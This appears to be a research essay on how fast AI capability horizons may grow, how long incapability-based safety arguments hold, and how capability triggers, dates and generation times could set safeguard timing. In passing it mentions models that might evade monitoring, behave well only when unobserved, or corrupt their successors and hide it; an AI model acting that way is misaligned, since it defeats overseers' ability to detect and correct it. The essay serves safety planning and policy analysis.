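A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. The case for current models depends heavily on the first argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic never intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low in July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and put less weight on safeguards or on training meant to give the models good aims.

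METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. So if the models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reviewers would not have had a strong second argument that the risk was low.

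Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. It rates this kind of risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because it had since tested the model itself and found it incapable of research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any field.

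A lack of reports becomes convincing only after people have used a model for a while. Opus 4.6 had been out for about three months by then. If companies start replacing models sooner, this reassurance will come later in each model's life, perhaps after a more capable successor is in use.

How long an argument from incapability remains valid depends on how far the model is from a dangerous level of capability. The next table uses the same starting horizon and pace as before.

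| Dangerous horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 8% shorter | Logistic, ceiling of 80 hours | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 23 months | 12 months | 11 months | Never | 48 years |
| 100 times | 47 months | 24 months | 19 months | Never | Effectively never |
| 1,000 times | 70 months | 36 months | 25 months | Never | Effectively never |

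Under steady growth with a doubling time of 3.6 months, each factor of ten in the margin adds a year. If doublings speed up, the first factor of ten adds 11 months, the second eight and the third six. A wide margin is therefore much less reassuring under acceleration than it looks today.

The margin is hard to know. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which amounts to about four months of growth at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

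The 50% horizon can also understate risk, because someone trying to cause harm may not need to succeed half the time. With β at 1 in METR's formula, a model has a 10% chance of completing tasks nine times as long as its horizon, which is 360 hours for a model with a 40-hour horizon. Ten independent attempts would then have a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably lower, but attempts can be cheap, such as the $168 runs on Zero Energy. A safety argument that seems likely to hold for another year when judged at a 50% success rate may therefore already be wrong at 10%.

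A developer needs to know how long it has to build a safety case that doesn't depend on incapability. It takes time to test whether monitoring catches a model that tries to evade it, or whether good behaviour continues when the model thinks nobody is watching. If that work takes two years and the argument from incapability holds for only one, the developer will have no good argument for a year unless it slows down.

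### How much warning each curve gives

Logarithmic growth gives the most warning. Under the logarithmic curve in the tables, the horizon reaches one working month in late 2029, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would bring it there by mid-2027. Each new test stays useful longer than the one it replaced, and reviewers have more time for each successive advance. But growth never stops, so the safety work is never finished. A safeguard that is good enough for the next twenty years may still fail eventually, and an institution that has seen little change for years may lose the staff and budget it will later need.

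The warning also depends on what grows logarithmically. In the tables, it is the horizon in hours, which would take more than a billion years to reach one working year. If the number of doublings grew logarithmically instead, from the same starting point and at the same initial pace, the horizon would reach one working year in less than four and a half years. A reader needs to know which quantity is meant before taking reassurance from the claim that "capability grows logarithmically."

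If growth levels off, analysts get time to study one level of capability properly. Under the logistic curve in the tables, the horizon grows by less than 1% during the third review. Researchers could repeat experiments on models similar to those they had already tested, and a test too hard for the best model would still be useful years later.

If capability follows an S-curve, safety depends on where the ceiling lies. If the ceiling is below the dangerous level, the argument that models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities remains valid indefinitely. If it is above that level, people will need safeguards against dangerous models indefinitely. Harm could keep growing even after capability levels off, because companies could still run more copies of the models and connect them to more systems. A new technique could also start another S-curve, perhaps after evaluators had stopped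 building harder tests.

Steady exponential growth is easier to plan around than its reputation suggests, because each doubling takes the same amount of time. If a new kind of safeguard takes a year to develop and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, work has to start when the best models' horizon is a tenth of the level that requires the safeguard, and that fraction stays the same from year to year. But the cost of timing people on tasks rises tenfold a year, so evaluators have to get much bigger budgets, accept rougher measurements or find another method.

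If capability growth accelerates, analysts have few model generations to learn from. Suppose companies release a new generation every three months. If the horizon doubles steadily every 3.6 months, each generation multiplies it by 1.8. If doublings speed up as in the tables, the first generation multiplies the horizon by almost the same amount, but the one released after 33 months multiplies it by more than 6, and the one released nine months later by more than 300. The curve may stop matching actual progress well before then. But if it held for even half that time, analysts would have to judge each model from experience with much weaker predecessors.

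Ord's paper for Forethought gives this as one of several reasons why AI systems that improve their successors could be extremely dangerous. Large jumps between releases would prevent society from learning from the harms of models with intermediate abilities. Faster development would probably also outpace the things that reduce risk, including technical safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand and respond.

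AI may also speed up safety research, but Newsroom America reported that the models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which isn't encouraging. If safety analysis depends more on judgement than capability research does, faster growth would leave it further behind.

Ord also worries that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Analysts would then have to catch the problem in that AI's generation, because later generations would inherit it and might hide it better. They would have less time to do this if generations were shorter.

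His remaining reason is that faster growth widens the gap between the leading company and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. The review-time table shows this effect for a rival six months behind. If the horizon doubles steadily every seven months, the leader's stays 1.8 times as long as the rival's. If doubling times shrink, it becomes eight times as long within two years.

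Progress can become much faster without changing the shape of the curve, even if growth is no faster than exponential. Ord points out that if AI sped up progress tenfold, replacing A(t) with A(10t), each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress. A doubling time of seven months would become three weeks, and the horizon would grow 380-fold during a six-month review. Under a logistic curve, the same speed-up would bring the plateau in a tenth of the time, leaving little chance to prepare. Analysts should therefore track the pace of progress as closely as the shape of the curve.

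### The cost of preparing for the wrong curve

Suppose a company wants a safeguard ready when the best horizon is ten times today's. It uses a growth curve to set the deadline and finishes exactly on time. The table shows what happens if the curve is wrong.

| The plan assumes | Actually doubling every 7 months | Actually doubling every 3.6 months | Actually, each doubling is 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
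| Doubling every 7 months | On time | 11 months late | 12 months late |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 11 months early | On time | 1 month late |
| Each doubling 8% shorter, starting at 3.6 months | 12 months early | 1 month early | On time |

For a tenfold increase, getting the current pace wrong throws the forecast off by almost a year, while missing the acceleration throws it off by only a month. For a thousandfold increase, missing the acceleration would throw it off by nearly 11 months. A planner preparing for the next generation or two should therefore put most effort into measuring the current pace. The dispute over the curve's shape matters more for slow projects, such as passing laws or developing a new field of safety research.

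Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast capabilities would grow, as Cotra did in January. In April, Lee extended a trend of the horizon doubling every six or seven months and projected that it would reach one working week sometime in 2027. The reported horizon reached that length in November 2026. AISI made a similar mistake about Zero Energy.

Preparing too early also does harm, often to different people. A company may delay a useful model because of a danger that is still years away, or a government may restrict harmless models. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google shows how this could happen. If the danger depends on how well models do messy real work rather than tidy tests, a planner who takes the benchmark trend literally could act a year and a half too soon. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to act on a real one.

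How much caution is reasonable depends on the action a planner is considering. Building a test that is too hard for today's models wastes little, because it will be useful when better models arrive. Better monitoring also wastes little, because it improves security whatever the growth curve. Halting development wastes far more if it turns out to be unnecessary. So the risk of fast growth is a good reason to prepare tests and safeguards early, but a decision to stop needs more evidence about how close the danger is.

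### Rules based on capability, dates or generation times

A company or government that can't tell which curve is right can tie its rules to something it can observe. One option is a capability trigger, such as requiring stronger safeguards before anyone uses a model whose horizon is above a certain length. This works under every curve because the rule takes effect whenever a model passes that length.

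It works only if someone can measure the level in time. The judgement by METR that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold came out only in November. Companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves, as Anthropic did with this one in its August report. To allow for delays, the trigger has to be below the level that is actually dangerous:

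trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/D)

L is the number of months that people need to measure the model, review the results and put safeguards in place, and D is again the doubling time. If L is nine months, the trigger should be 2.4 times below the dangerous level if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 5.7 times below it if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Allowing for ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 as well raises these factors to 5.6 and 13. If growth accelerates, the safety margin has to keep growing. After 18 months of the shrinking doubling times used above, nine months' notice would require a trigger 29 times below the dangerous level, even before allowing for measurement error.

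A date is easier to observe. A rule can require a new review every six months or a certain safeguard by a certain day, and nobody can dispute whether the date has passed. The rule also still applies when no usable tests are left. But choosing a date means assuming a growth curve. Six-monthly reviews would soon be more than sufficient if growth levelled off, and would fall further behind if it accelerated. Dates are more useful as a backstop. A rule could require a review after the horizon doubles or after four months, whichever comes first, so that the review would still happen if evaluators missed a doubling.

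A regulator could also use the generation times that Ord wants companies to report, especially those for pretraining and the later reinforcement learning. These times could give an earlier warning than capability scores. If generations shorten from six months to three, the regulator would learn, before the resulting models exist, that its reviews need to be faster. A four-month review, for example, would end after the developer already had the next generation.

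The generation time alone doesn't show how fast capability is growing, since each generation could bring a larger gain than the last. Companies may also resist publishing such details, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of research speed suggest. A confidential report to a regulator might address that concern, but someone would still have to check the figures. Evaluators with access to internal systems could do that better than outsiders reading a company's summary.

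Generation times would be most useful for adjusting the other rules. A regulator could base trigger levels on measured capability, keep fixed dates in case the measurements fail, and widen the margins when generations get shorter. This doesn't require a correct forecast, but people must have the authority to change the rules within months.

Ord also lists limits on how much capability may rise per month and compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels, though he doesn't assess how well they would work. Both would restrict growth directly, so analysts would no longer have to keep up with it. Under a limit of one doubling every seven months, capability could grow at most 1.8-fold during a six-month review, whatever curve AI would otherwise have followed. The limit would have to specify a measure, because a doubling of the time horizon is only a few points on the ECI. It would also have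 to cover models that companies use internally, since those can speed up research before release.

A pause between generations is simpler to enforce. If each generation had to wait for a four-month review of the one before, there could be at most three a year, and if each doubled the horizon, the horizon could grow at most eightfold a year. If the gains per generation started to rise, the pause would not be enough, and the developer would also have to limit how much each generation improved on the last.
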